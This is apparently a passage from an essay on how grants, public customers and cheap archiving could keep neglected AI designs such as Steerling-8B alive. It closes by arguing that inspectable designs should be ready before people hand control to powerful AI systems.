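Grants can support a particular design directly, but funders may change direction, as ARIA did when it moved away from machine learning research. Public funders can't match what companies spend on AI, but they don't need to match it to keep a design alive. The chip time for Steerling-8B's main training run would cost about $320,000, so $20 million a year would pay for about sixty runs of that size, or fewer runs and a permanent staff. Weight-sparse transformers would cost far more to develop at a useful scale because they need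 much more computing.

Customers can sometimes keep a design alive more cheaply than grants can. Railways and factories kept using direct current for decades because it suited them. Klinger and colleagues point out that education has less data than advertising and that doctors may need systems they can inspect. If public schools and hospitals bought AI designed for those needs, its makers would have a reason to keep improving it.

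For most neglected AI designs, it is probably enough to preserve them cheaply. Unlike a reactor, a program can be copied exactly, and storing its code, data and trained weights costs very little. But old code stops working as chips and software change, and it may not show why its makers made certain choices. Someone should retrain each design on current machines every few years and write down what went wrong. AI agents could do much of this work.

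A design that people could check before trusting it with something dangerous is a better candidate for full development. Keeping a rival in reserve, as in the example, helps only if people discover the fault while they can still switch. If a fault in a powerful AI system might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed it, people would need to have the checkable system ready before they handed over control.
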